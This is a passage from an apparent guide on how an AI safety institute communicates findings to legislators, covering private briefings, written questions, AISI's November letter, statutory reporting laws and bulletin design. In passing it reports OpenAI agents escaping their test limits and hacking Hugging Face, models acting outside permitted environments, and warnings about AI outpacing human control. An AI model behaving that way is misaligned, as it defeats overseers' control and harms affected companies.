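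Expressing doubt is harder. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read parts of AISI's letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the select committee chairs. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI was right to put the doubt in the same sentence as the warning, because Burnham then read out both. But Associated Press paraphrased the doubt that day as "though is not certain", which expresses much less doubt. The original wording is also difficult to act on, because "could" and "highly uncertain" together are compatible with a chance of 10 per cent or of 60 per cent.

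British intelligence analysts assign fixed ranges to words that express probability. "Likely" means 55 to 75 per cent, and "highly likely" means 80 to 90. A safety body can use the same scale and print the numbers beside the words. It should also state how good the evidence is, since an estimate of 60 per cent may come from hundreds of tests or from two experts' hunches. If nobody has tested something, the body should say that it does not know.

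A demonstration helps members who have never seen an AI agent at work, but it can also mislead them, because a team will naturally show a run that went well. Model K, in the earlier example, completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so a recording of one success would make it look far more dependable than it is. To avoid this, the team can let a member pick a number from one to ten, then play the recording of that attempt. The audience then has a 70 per cent chance of watching a failure, and the team can show a success afterwards for comparison. A recording is safer than a live test, which may fail for an unrelated reason or put a harmful answer on the screen.

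### Taking questions, keeping a record and following up

Questions should take up about half of the meeting, because members can read the claims elsewhere. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited the heads of the largest AI companies to a closed forum for senators. The forum let the executives present their views, but it was a poor way for senators to test them, because Schumer had senators submit their questions in writing. Elizabeth Warren complained publicly that senators could not question the guests themselves.

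An official who cannot answer a question should say whether they don't know the answer or the information is confidential. If it is confidential, the official should also name who could release it, so that the legislator knows whom to ask.

Someone from the safety body and someone from the committee's staff should agree on a one-page note on the day of the briefing. It should list who attended, the exact wording of the claims, the questions, and any answers that officials promised to provide, each with a name and a date. Without it, a member and an official may sincerely disagree a year later about whether there was a warning.

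Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, asked Anthropic in 2026 about the incidents it had disclosed that July. The company replied on 24 August, and Casar wrote back that the reply was insufficient. It did not include the logs he had requested or the number of times in the past year that a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but Casar still did not know which models, kinds of test or period they covered. Nobody can judge how thorough the review was without those facts. A safety body that follows up with a large number and does not describe what it counted will get the same response.

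Three weeks is a realistic target for a written answer on a technical subject. The Treasury Committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, about frontier models on 25 June (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The centre replied on 16 July (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The committee published both letters on 2 September, so members outside the committee waited almost seven weeks longer to read the reply.

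### A committee's attempt to meet AISI

The Business and Trade Committee had much less success with AISI that summer. On 8 July 2026 it questioned its final panel of witnesses on AI and the future of the workforce, which included Narayan. It asked for time with AISI either shortly before the hearing or later that month.

AISI confirmed nothing until the week of 7 September, when it proposed a date in the conference recess. The Commons does not sit during this autumn break for the parties' annual conferences. Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to de Zoete that Monday, copying the letter to Narayan. He said that the meeting was central to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry, and that Parliament did not expect public institutions to work with it in this way. He asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September. Narayan published his update on AI capabilities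 the same day, as a written statement, which reaches every member but gives them no chance to ask what terms such as "reliably" mean.

De Zoete wrote to Byrne in September. The passages ITPro quoted concern AISI's access to models and do not mention a meeting. Byrne also wrote to Narayan about regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on trust and AI security and looked forward to meeting Byrne in October.

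That public hearing took place on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), published under the committee's new name, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, followed by representatives of four companies. AISI appeared on the last panel with senior officials, about three months after the committee had asked to meet it. Neither the committee nor AISI seems to have published a record of the private meeting, so it may never have happened.

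AISI had some excuses, since the Commons spends most of August in recess and the government was reorganising its departments. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, records that the changes came on 21 July, that Narayan would work across two departments, and that Byrne himself had to ask the new secretary of state for details of the remit and ministers' responsibilities. British officials speak to committees on behalf of their ministers, so AISI may have been waiting for permission. None of this explains the date, because Parliament publishes its recesses in advance and anyone offering a meeting could have checked them.

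A safety body can fix this with little effort. It can name one person to handle requests from legislators, acknowledge each request within two working days, and within ten offer three dates in sitting weeks. It can also book a session with the main committee every three months and cancel it only if the chair agrees. These arrangements should continue through any reorganisation. In February 2025 Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses informed about AISI's work. The next minister could forget that personal promise, so a written agreement between the committee and AISI would be more durable.

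Some committees avoid the problem by writing to the minister. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a letter dated 4 September 2026, the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan for an update on several AI matters, beginning with the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July. A letter is easier to arrange than a meeting and leaves a record, but the minister's office can polish each answer, and members must wait for a reply before asking a follow-up question.

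### Using the legislature's own advisers

Few legislators can judge whether 3 successes in 10 attempts support an official's claim. Legislatures employ advisers who can, and because these advisers do not work for the government, they can tell members when the claim is weak.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both Houses with short briefings, which outside specialists review before publication. The House of Commons Library also answers members' questions and writes longer guides. It published its guide *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) on 12 October, the day before the committee's hearing. *AI safety* describes continuing disagreement over what the risks from AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A member who had read it would know to ask AISI which of its views other experts dispute. But neither office can make AISI hand over its data.

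The American offices are larger. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions in confidence, so a member can ask something basic without embarrassment. It does not recommend policies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and has a legal right to agencies' records, with some limits for intelligence. It set up a science and technology team in 2019. CRS is the better office to call the day before a briefing. If members come to doubt an agency's tests, they can ask GAO to review them.

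Congress once had an office solely for this work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened in the early 1970s under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. In 1984 it published the physicist Ashton Carter's study of President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. Carter, who had seen classified government research, concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be the basis of public expectations or national policy. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the study, but OTA had outside experts review it and then stood by it. Members of Congress who knew nothing about lasers could now see why a well-informed person disagreed with the Pentagon.

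A new Republican majority stopped funding OTA in 1995. Its critics argued that other offices could do the work and that its reports, some of which took two years, often arrived too late for the decisions they concerned. Delay would be a more serious problem for AI, where a model can be out of date within months. An adviser can work faster by checking a briefing instead of studying a field. The safety body sends its claims and an unclassified description of its methods two days before the briefing. The adviser then finds out how many attempts the testers made, what tools they gave the model, whether they measured the human baseline or guessed it, and how earlier models did on the same test. One page of comments is enough. The adviser cannot tell whether the testers recorded their results honestly without access to the data.

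### How private briefings go wrong

If the safety body invites only members who support the government, the others will treat its briefings as the government's case. Friendly members are easy to invite because they reply quickly and ask gentle questions. The body can correct this by offering every party the same claims within two days and publishing each briefing's date, subject and attendees. It can also leave an unclassified version in the libraries of both Houses, as Kyle did with his 2025 letter, so members who missed the meeting can read it.

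Secrecy can prevent legislators from checking a claim or getting help with it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller left a White House briefing on a secret surveillance programme with serious doubts, but he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, explaining that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, and kept a sealed copy of the letter. The public learned of the letter more than two years later, after a newspaper had exposed the programme. In the meantime, the administration could claim that it had informed Congress.

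A safety body could do the same to a committee without intending to. Before the meeting, it should agree on at least one adviser members may discuss everything with, and give that person clearance if necessary. It should also give members a sentence they can use in public straight away. If a member already knows a fact in the briefing from another source, the briefing should not stop them from repeating it. Some politicians refuse confidential briefings to avoid that restriction, and a written list of what is confidential would reassure them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later argued for a broader right to know. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary of the committee's report, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, companies, the public and Parliament are all entitled to know who sets the limits on AI and what evidence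 those limits are based on.

Officials can also frighten members without giving them anything to decide, which leaves them able only to worry or talk to a journalist. After the October hearing, Byrne's committee quoted him as saying officials had admitted that the government still had not decided how or when it would act. The team should end the briefing with choices members can make themselves, such as writing to a minister with a deadline, calling a public hearing or amending a bill. Civil servants in Britain must stay politically impartial, so they should describe the likely consequences of each choice, including doing nothing, and leave the recommendation to others. If members have no decision to make, a written note will probably be enough.

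### An agenda for 45 minutes

The invented model K can serve once more. It will launch in three weeks, and AISI is briefing seven members of a select committee, two of their staff and an adviser from POST. Nobody in the room apart from the officials knows the model's name. The members received one page the day before, with four claims:

1. With its safeguards off, an unreleased model completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack takes a skilled person about 20 hours. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent.
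2. The model is likely (55 to 75 per cent) to be able to break into real organisations with weak security without expert help. This is a judgement from simulations.
3. We do not know how it would do against an active security team, because nobody has tested that.
4. A model that anyone can download is highly likely (80 to 90 per cent) to match it within a year. Recent open models have performed like closed ones from four to seven months earlier, but the gap could widen.

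| Minutes | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Introductions, and a reminder of what members may repeat and when the restriction ends | Committee chair |
| 3–10 | The four claims, with the reason for each level of confidence | AISI's lead tester |
| 10–17 | A shortened recording of one attempt that a member picks at random, then one success | AISI's lead tester |
| 17–35 | Questions, with the parties taking turns and the POST adviser able to ask for details | Committee chair |
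| 35–41 | Choices for the committee: ask ministers by Friday whether they will warn operators of essential services, plan a public hearing after the launch, or wait for more tests | Committee chair, with AISI explaining the consequences |
| 41–45 | Reading back the claims, the unanswered questions, and who will answer each by what date | Committee clerk |

In eighteen minutes, each of the seven members gets about two and a half minutes, enough for one question and perhaps a short follow-up. The team answers the remaining questions in writing within three weeks, or before the launch if they affect the choice about warnings. A month later, the clerk can ask members what the success rate was and whether the network had defenders. AISI could use wrong answers to identify which claims to rewrite, though this check can't replace a proper experiment.

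A vote in the chamber can take members away for fifteen minutes with little warning. If that happens, the team should skip the recording to leave time for questions.

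## Informing a legislature on the record

A member who learns something in a private briefing usually cannot quote it in a debate or hold a minister to it a year later. To do either, the member needs officials to answer in public, where anyone can look up what the government claimed and when. AISI's knowledge can reach Parliament through committee evidence, answers to members' questions, published letters and papers that ministers leave in the parliamentary libraries. Some laws also require regular reports. Someone other than the testers often approves the final wording.

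### Who chooses the words and who can demand them

A committee takes oral evidence by questioning witnesses, normally in public, and publishes a transcript. Witnesses may correct slips in the transcript but may not change the meaning of what they said. Civil servants have less freedom than other witnesses because they speak for their ministers. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, they should also not disclose the advice they gave. AISI's director can therefore tell MPs what a test found, but he will probably decline to say what he urged the minister to do about it.

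A British parliamentary committee can summon almost anyone in the country except MPs and peers, so ministers attend only by convention. Its main sanction against people who refuse is embarrassment. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before a committee. The Commons formally admonished him in April 2019, but he became the prime minister's chief adviser that summer. American committees can issue subpoenas and ask the courts to enforce them, but the White House budget office clears federal agencies' written testimony before Congress sees it.

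Spoken claims are often imprecise. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. As LBC reported it, the claim included no totals and no definition of "AI-assisted". It would be true if the centre had received three reports in the previous six months and four in November. Because he made the claim on the record, any member can ask for the figures.

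Written evidence has room for figures and methods. The safety body drafts it, a minister approves it, and the committee then owns it and decides whether to publish it. Committees may also demand papers, but in practice only the whole House can force a department to hand them over, by a majority vote. In December 2018 MPs found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on leaving the European Union, and the government published the advice the next day. Governments with a comfortable majority seldom have to worry about such a vote.

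Any MP can send a minister a written question. Officials draft the answer and the minister approves it, by convention within about a week. Nobody can compel a full answer. On 5 March 2026 Narayan answered a question about AI and national security with four sentences on AISI's purpose and no test results. It is harder to answer a narrower question that way, such as how many models AISI tested before release in 2025 and for how many it found a way around the safeguards. If the minister refuses to give those two numbers, the refusal also goes on the record.

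Oral questions get a quicker response, but ministers can deflect them more easily. When Davey asked about a report that Anthropic had withheld its model from AISI, Burnham replied that Davey was "absolutely right" about risks to national security and that AI could also help keep people safe. As given in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, his reply neither confirmed nor denied the report.

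Ministers can also place documents in the libraries of both Houses, which suits material too long for an answer. Kyle (2025) deposited his letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, about AISI's new name. He told her that he had instructed AISI to test models wherever they came from, and that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a clear upward trend over 18 months, but he gave no measurement of that trend. The letter is dated ten days after he announced the change at a conference in Munich. Other members cannot deposit papers or require a minister to do so, so ministers control this channel more completely than any other.

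In published correspondence, whoever signs a letter controls its wording, but the recipient often decides whether the public sees it.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed their letter of 29 November 2026 to Burnham. Parliament heard about it because he chose to read from it the next day. The letter is four pages long, and press reports quote or paraphrase most of its argument.

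AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and AISI saw evidence that this practice was accelerating. It could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quotes AISI as writing that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". AISI also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary of a report by the broadcaster ntv, AISI added that no known method fully ensures that models act as their developers intend.

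The business magazine Inc. Russia published a detailed account of the evidence. AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI contributed substantially to more than 90 per cent of the research, but Anthropic had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's list prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

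These figures support the claim that companies are using far more AI in research, but they are weaker evidence that AI will soon do the research alone. The 26 per cent may be the easiest tasks to hand over, and the rest could take much longer. The OpenAI figure may only measure how long agents ran, in which case almost 48 hours a day is about two agents running around the clock, which may produce much less than six extra colleagues would. List prices also do not show what the agents' work was worth.

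AISI acknowledged that many of the statistics came from the developers' own assessments. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said it had used its own models to rate how much of the work those models led. A committee should therefore ask AISI which figures it checked, how, and whether it saw the underlying records. AISI's tests measure what a finished model can do, so they cannot establish how a company divides work between its staff and its agents.

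The letter also contains an argument that does not depend on full automation. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other models. Mistakes that those models miss could affect the next generation of models. This danger seems easier to establish than recursive self-improvement, because it requires only that the output of AI systems grow faster than people's capacity to review it. It is also easier for a legislator to pursue, because a committee could ask each company how much of its research code a person reads before the company uses it.

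AISI also warned that secrecy may cause governments and independent researchers to learn about capabilities late. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them.

The doubts in the letter apply to different claims. AISI called the future extent of automation in AI research "highly uncertain", along with its own belief that capabilities could outpace human control. It wrote that progress might slow because of shortages of computing power and new training data, and because models cannot interpret ambiguous results on their own. But it expected that using AI to develop AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. The claim about safety techniques concerns a lack of evidence, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding that the techniques will fail, which AISI had not shown.

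To address the secrecy problem, AISI promised draft voluntary standards for industry within weeks, on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Voluntary standards suit AISI because it has no legal powers, but they do not solve the problem if a company does not follow them.

### From the committee room to the press

Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on AISI's letter. On Monday he read passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee and announced the new cabinet committee on AI. No 10 published the letter on the government website at 15.24 that afternoon.

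The letter probably did not cause the government to create the cabinet committee. The government announced the committee a day after the letter's date, along with a plan for Britain's G20 presidency, and preparing both probably took longer than a weekend. 10 Downing Street said Burnham based his assessment on conversations with AISI and company leaders over several days. AISI had probably already told him the substance of the letter, and the letter gave him a text to cite. The letter is still useful to Parliament because ministers cannot later claim that nobody had warned them by that date.

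The timing was less helpful to the members questioning him, who had little or no time to read the letter. If No 10 had sent it to them that morning in confidence, they could have asked Burnham how much of the evidence came from the companies. The government web page repeats the letter's title instead of summarising it, and links to a PDF with a warning that it may not work with screen readers. An ordinary web page with a three-sentence summary by AISI would have helped blind readers and reporters in a hurry.

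Several reports altered what AISI had written. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026) reported a finding that recursive self-improvement had sped up a lot. The site defined the term as AI helping to improve itself, which makes the claim roughly right. But readers who know Burnham's definition will conclude that machines already build their successors without human help. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, attributed AISI's conclusion to Burnham and reworded it inside quotation marks.

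ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* linked Burnham's comments to AISI's doubling times for cyber tasks, which AISI had revised since 2025. Those figures concern hacking and do not measure whether AI can design better AI. Lebanon24's *بريطانيا تحذّر* explained that the British warnings did not mean AI could already develop itself independently. Reuters attributed the phrase "has come a lot closer" to the letter, while the Associated Press attributed it to Burnham. Readers may give a technical body's judgement more weight than a politician's, so a reporter should check the phrase against the letter.

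The table shows what happened to the two statements of doubt in nine press and web reports and in No 10's own news release.

| Report | How far automation will go is "highly uncertain" | AISI is "highly uncertain" that AI could outpace control |
|---|---|---|
| LBC | Quoted | Quoted |
| Lebanon24 | Paraphrased | Quoted in translation |
| Inc. Russia | Paraphrased | Paraphrased |
| The Straits Times | Omitted | Quoted |
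| Associated Press | Omitted | Weakened to "not certain" |
| 10 Downing Street | Omitted | Omitted |
| ITPro | Omitted | Omitted |
| HeadTopics | Omitted | Omitted |
| bdnews24 | Omitted | Omitted |
| AIAIAI.FYI (plain-English version) | Omitted | Omitted |

Ten reports are too few to show how the press as a whole behaved, but they suggest that doubt gets lost in paraphrase. The reports that quoted AISI's conclusion at length kept the doubt it expressed, while most of those that paraphrased it did not. All ten still kept some form of "could" or "may", probably because the claim would have been plainly false without it.

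AISI could therefore make the doubt part of the main claim. For example, it could have written, "We do not know whether AI will advance faster than people's ability to control it, but on the current course it could." A reporter could still leave out the first half, but only by rewriting the sentence. A numerical probability would also help, because an editor who deletes it will notice that something is missing.

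No 10's omission was the easiest to prevent, since AISI and No 10 are both part of the government. A safety body should ask to approve any sentence in a ministerial news release that describes its findings.

### Letters written in reply to questions

The Treasury Committee took far longer to publish its summer exchange with the National Cyber Security Centre than No 10 took to publish AISI's letter, though the recess probably explains much of the delay. But the committee published its question with the reply, so anyone can check whether the National Cyber Security Centre answered it. No 10 published AISI's letter alone, so readers cannot tell whether Burnham had requested it or which questions he wanted it to cover.

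The committee also decided when to publish, whereas Burnham decided when to publish AISI's letter. A prime minister who disliked a letter could have kept it private. On an urgent subject, a committee could keep the advantages of an exchange and lose less time by publishing its question the day it goes out and the reply within two days of its arrival.

The House of Commons science committee set similar terms in its letter to Narayan of 4 September. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish both letters. Four of her questions concerned the escaped OpenAI agents, which had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework, what reporting requirements existed, what the government had discussed with developers, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

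The question about reporting requirements is the strongest, because the minister has to name some or admit there are none. A minister can answer the question about the framework by promising to keep it under review. Onwurah could have asked instead when OpenAI first told the British government about the incident, who received the message, and what AISI did in the following week.

She also asked four questions about Matt Clifford, the chair of a public research agency, who had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic. These concern a serious conflict of interest, but it would have been better to send them in a separate letter. AISI could help answer the questions about the incident but has no reason to comment on Clifford's job. A minister who receives all eight questions together can also write at length about the easier ones.

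### Reports that a law requires

Everything described so far depends on someone deciding to ask or publish, but a law can require a report by a set date. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the government nine months to publish a report on copyright and AI. No comparable duty covers AISI, which has no law of its own.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, imposes several duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

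| What the law requires | Who reports | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | Developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
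| Anonymised totals of incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature and governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| Anonymised totals of whistleblowers' reports | Attorney general | Legislature and governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| Advice on whether the law's definitions need updating | Department of Technology | Legislature | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 |

Companies must report on their internal use of models even if they never release them, which addresses the problem that AISI described. But the summaries go to an emergency office, and the law does not require that office to pass them on to legislators. Legislators receive yearly incident totals without company names, so they could not tell from a total of four whether one company had caused all four incidents.

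The definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether it counts. A low number of incidents in the first report might mean that little went wrong, or that most of what went wrong fell outside the definition. The emergency office should explain which before legislators quote the number.

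New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. They will send these reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office must issue a report every year, but it cannot cover a full year of incidents until 2028.

Annual reports are slow for this subject. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold between reports. A yearly report is still useful for checking whether the government did what it promised and for recording figures that members can compare over time.

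Britain's Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body, has a better-designed duty. It must report to Parliament by 30 June each year on the country's progress toward its emissions targets, and the government must reply by 15 October. Because the committee and ministers write separately, readers can see where they disagree. Ministers cannot hide poor progress by declining to publish, though they can still write a vague reply.

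### *Guardrails for Growth* and Parliament's right to know

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, the committee found that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. It listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models, the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and inadequate protection for whistleblowers.

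The committee proposed that ministers decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament, and that AISI supply the technical evidence for those decisions. A new regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. It could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, block a model's release and suspend a service.

A good argument for this arrangement is that AISI's staff can study the technical question of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but have no mandate to make the political decision of how much of that risk to accept in return for better medicines. Keeping enforcement elsewhere may also help AISI's relations with developers, whose engineers will probably speak more openly to researchers who cannot fine them. That advantage would shrink if AISI had to pass everything it learned to the regulator, so a bill would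 need to specify what it must pass on.

The committee said that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, what right they have to challenge them, and who acts when someone breaches them. A minister could answer most of these questions in a single published document. The evidence is harder to provide, because it changes with every new model and AISI gives much of it to ministers in private. Burnham provided some of it by publishing the November letter, but nothing obliges him or his successor to do so again.

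A bill could turn that entitlement into a duty modelled on the Climate Change Committee's. The clause might read:

> AISI must report to both Houses by 30 June each year. The report must state what AISI tested, how its main measurements changed, how confident it is in its conclusions, and which evidence from developers was not independently checked. Ministers may remove only material that would endanger national security or reveal a trade secret, and must mark each removal. The government must publish a reply by 15 October.

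Marking redactions lets members ask about them. The Intelligence and Security Committee already prints asterisks in its reports where the government has removed text. Companies might share less information with AISI if they expect it to appear in an annual report, so the clause protects trade secrets. Ministers could abuse that exception, so Parliament might let a small group of members read the full version in confidence and object to particular cuts.

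By convention, the government answers a committee's report within two months, so its reply to *Guardrails for Growth* is due in January 2027. Burnham's announcements on 30 November only partly overlap with the report. He wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and he wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage those risks. To achieve this, he asked companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's expertise and called for international agreement. The committee also supports international agreement but does not want domestic safeguards to wait for it. It gave ministers three months to publish their aims for the G20 presidency, with negotiating priorities, milestones and the names of the ministers responsible.

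## Writing regular bulletins for officials and legislators

A bulletin is a short written update sent to a fixed readership on a schedule or after a stated trigger. It can cover the months between annual reports to Parliament, and it takes less of everyone's time than a briefing.

Ministers have given little detail of how AISI keeps the rest of government informed. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked what mechanisms AISI had for receiving systematic information about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. Narayan replied that AISI shares its insights with government departments to help them manage such risks. He did not mention a format, a schedule or Parliament. Departments may already receive regular updates that he saw no reason to describe, but he did not name any that legislators could request.

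### Designing a single page

The body should start by listing perhaps 40 readers. These could include the secretary of the new cabinet committee on AI, departments' chief scientific advisers, the chairs and clerks of the relevant select committees, opposition spokespeople, and an adviser at POST. The list should record each reader's role as well as their name, because people change jobs. The reorganisation of July 2026 would have made a list of names alone partly out of date within a day.

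Everyone on the list should get the same text at the same time, so the text has to be unclassified. If ministers also need classified details, the body can send them a separate note. If it sent two versions of the bulletin under one title, MPs would wonder what officials had cut from theirs.

British intelligence analysts already have rules for this kind of writing. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, asks them to put their key judgements where a reader can find them quickly, explain any change from earlier assessments, and tie the work to something the reader needs to know. An AI bulletin can follow the same rules on one page:

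1. the main finding in one sentence, with its number and conditions, which also serves as the subject line of the email
2. what has changed since the last issue, on the same measure
3. how sure the authors are, and what evidence would change their minds
4. what the finding means for a named decision, who makes that decision, and by when
5. corrections to earlier issues
6. the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions

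The decision that a finding affects is the hardest part to write. "The Cabinet Office chooses in March which old systems to replace first" gives one official a reason to keep reading, whereas "This has implications for cybersecurity" is true of almost any result and helps nobody. Bulletin writers can ask their readers every three months which decisions are coming. They can then describe what a result means for a decision without recommending an outcome. If a finding affects no decision that anyone can name, it can usually wait for a longer publication. AISI has one in its Frontier AI Trends Report, which is becoming a regular publication, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

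The intelligence standards also require analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between organisations. If AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre disagree about how soon criminals will have a capability, the bulletin should include a sentence on the disagreement. Otherwise a minister may hear two confident and incompatible accounts in the same week.

### How often to publish

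Suppose a capability doubles every d months and a reader's information is T months old. The current figure is then larger than the one the reader has in mind by a factor of

2^(T/d)

AISI's estimates of d for cyber tasks have included eight months and 4.7 months.

| Age of the reader's information | Behind by, if d = 8 | Behind by, if d = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
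| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

By the same formula, the body has to update readers every d × log₂F months to keep them from falling behind by more than a factor of F. For a factor of 1.5, that is a little under five months at the slower rate and a little under three at the faster, so a quarterly bulletin is a sensible default. Monthly issues would mostly report noise, because the capability grows by only 9 to 16 per cent in a month and a test with 20 attempts cannot detect a change that small.

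T runs from the day of the measurement, so it includes the time taken for approval, which can be long. If two months pass between test and publication, a reader of a quarterly bulletin has five-month-old information just before the next issue arrives, and is behind by a factor of 1.5 or 2.1. Cutting those two months to two weeks would help that reader as much as publishing twice as often, and would probably cost less. The minister's office could approve the template and standard wording once, then check only the new figures each quarter.

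The calculation assumes steady growth, but progress comes in jumps when companies release models, so a reader who has been up to date for four months can fall far behind in an afternoon. The doubling time can also change, as AISI's estimates of it have. The factor measures the length of tasks, not the danger they pose. Growth from two hours to four may matter little to a bank, while growth from 15 hours to 30 takes models past the 20 hours that a skilled person needs for AISI's simulated network attack. The formula also doesn't apply to things that do not double, such as regulations. Each issue should print the doubling time so that readers can roughly correct old figures themselves.

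### A yearly report that could not wait a year

The best-known scheduled publication on AI risk is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, so AISI's staff already know how to produce a document that many governments have to comment on.

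The first edition came out in January 2025 and the next full edition in February 2026, with two updates in between. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, covered new capabilities and their risks. Bengio explained in the foreword that important changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management.

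*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an article by three of the writers published with the first update, reports that the length of software tasks the best systems completed half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. That is at least a threefold increase in seven months. The formula gives a factor of 1.8 for a doubling time of eight months and 2.8 for 4.7 months, so software skills were growing at least as fast as the faster of AISI's rates for cyber tasks. A policymaker who relied on the January edition was well behind before the update was published on 15 October (Australian government, *First key update*, 2025).

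Both updates open with about a page of highlights, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a one-page list of developments since the previous year. That list is the closest thing in the series to a bulletin, though it sits inside a document of about 150 pages. It is also hard to compare with earlier issues. The October update reported that AI could complete tasks of over two hours with 50 per cent reliability. Four months later, the 2026 list said that AI agents could "reliably complete" coding tasks of "about half an hour". A minister comparing the two might conclude that AI had become less capable. "Reliably" probably refers to a stricter success rate, but the list does not explain this. A bulletin should therefore use the same success rate in every issue, and if the rate has to change, the first issue to use the new rate should give the figures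 for both.

The series also doesn't cover which decisions ministers face or when they have to make them. It makes no policy recommendations, and its readers are in more than 30 countries with different laws and timetables, so national bodies have to add this information. A national summary can contain much less than the original. The Australian government's page on the first update reduces the findings to just three bullet points, the first of which is that capabilities have "improved significantly" in areas including mathematics and coding. The points are quick to read, but they contain no figures, so nobody could use them to work out what had changed by the next issue.

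A 40-member United Nations panel co-chaired by Bengio has published a preliminary report and plans a series, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Legislators are unlikely to read every report of this kind, so a national bulletin could pick out the one finding that bears on a decision at home.

### Saying how likely something is

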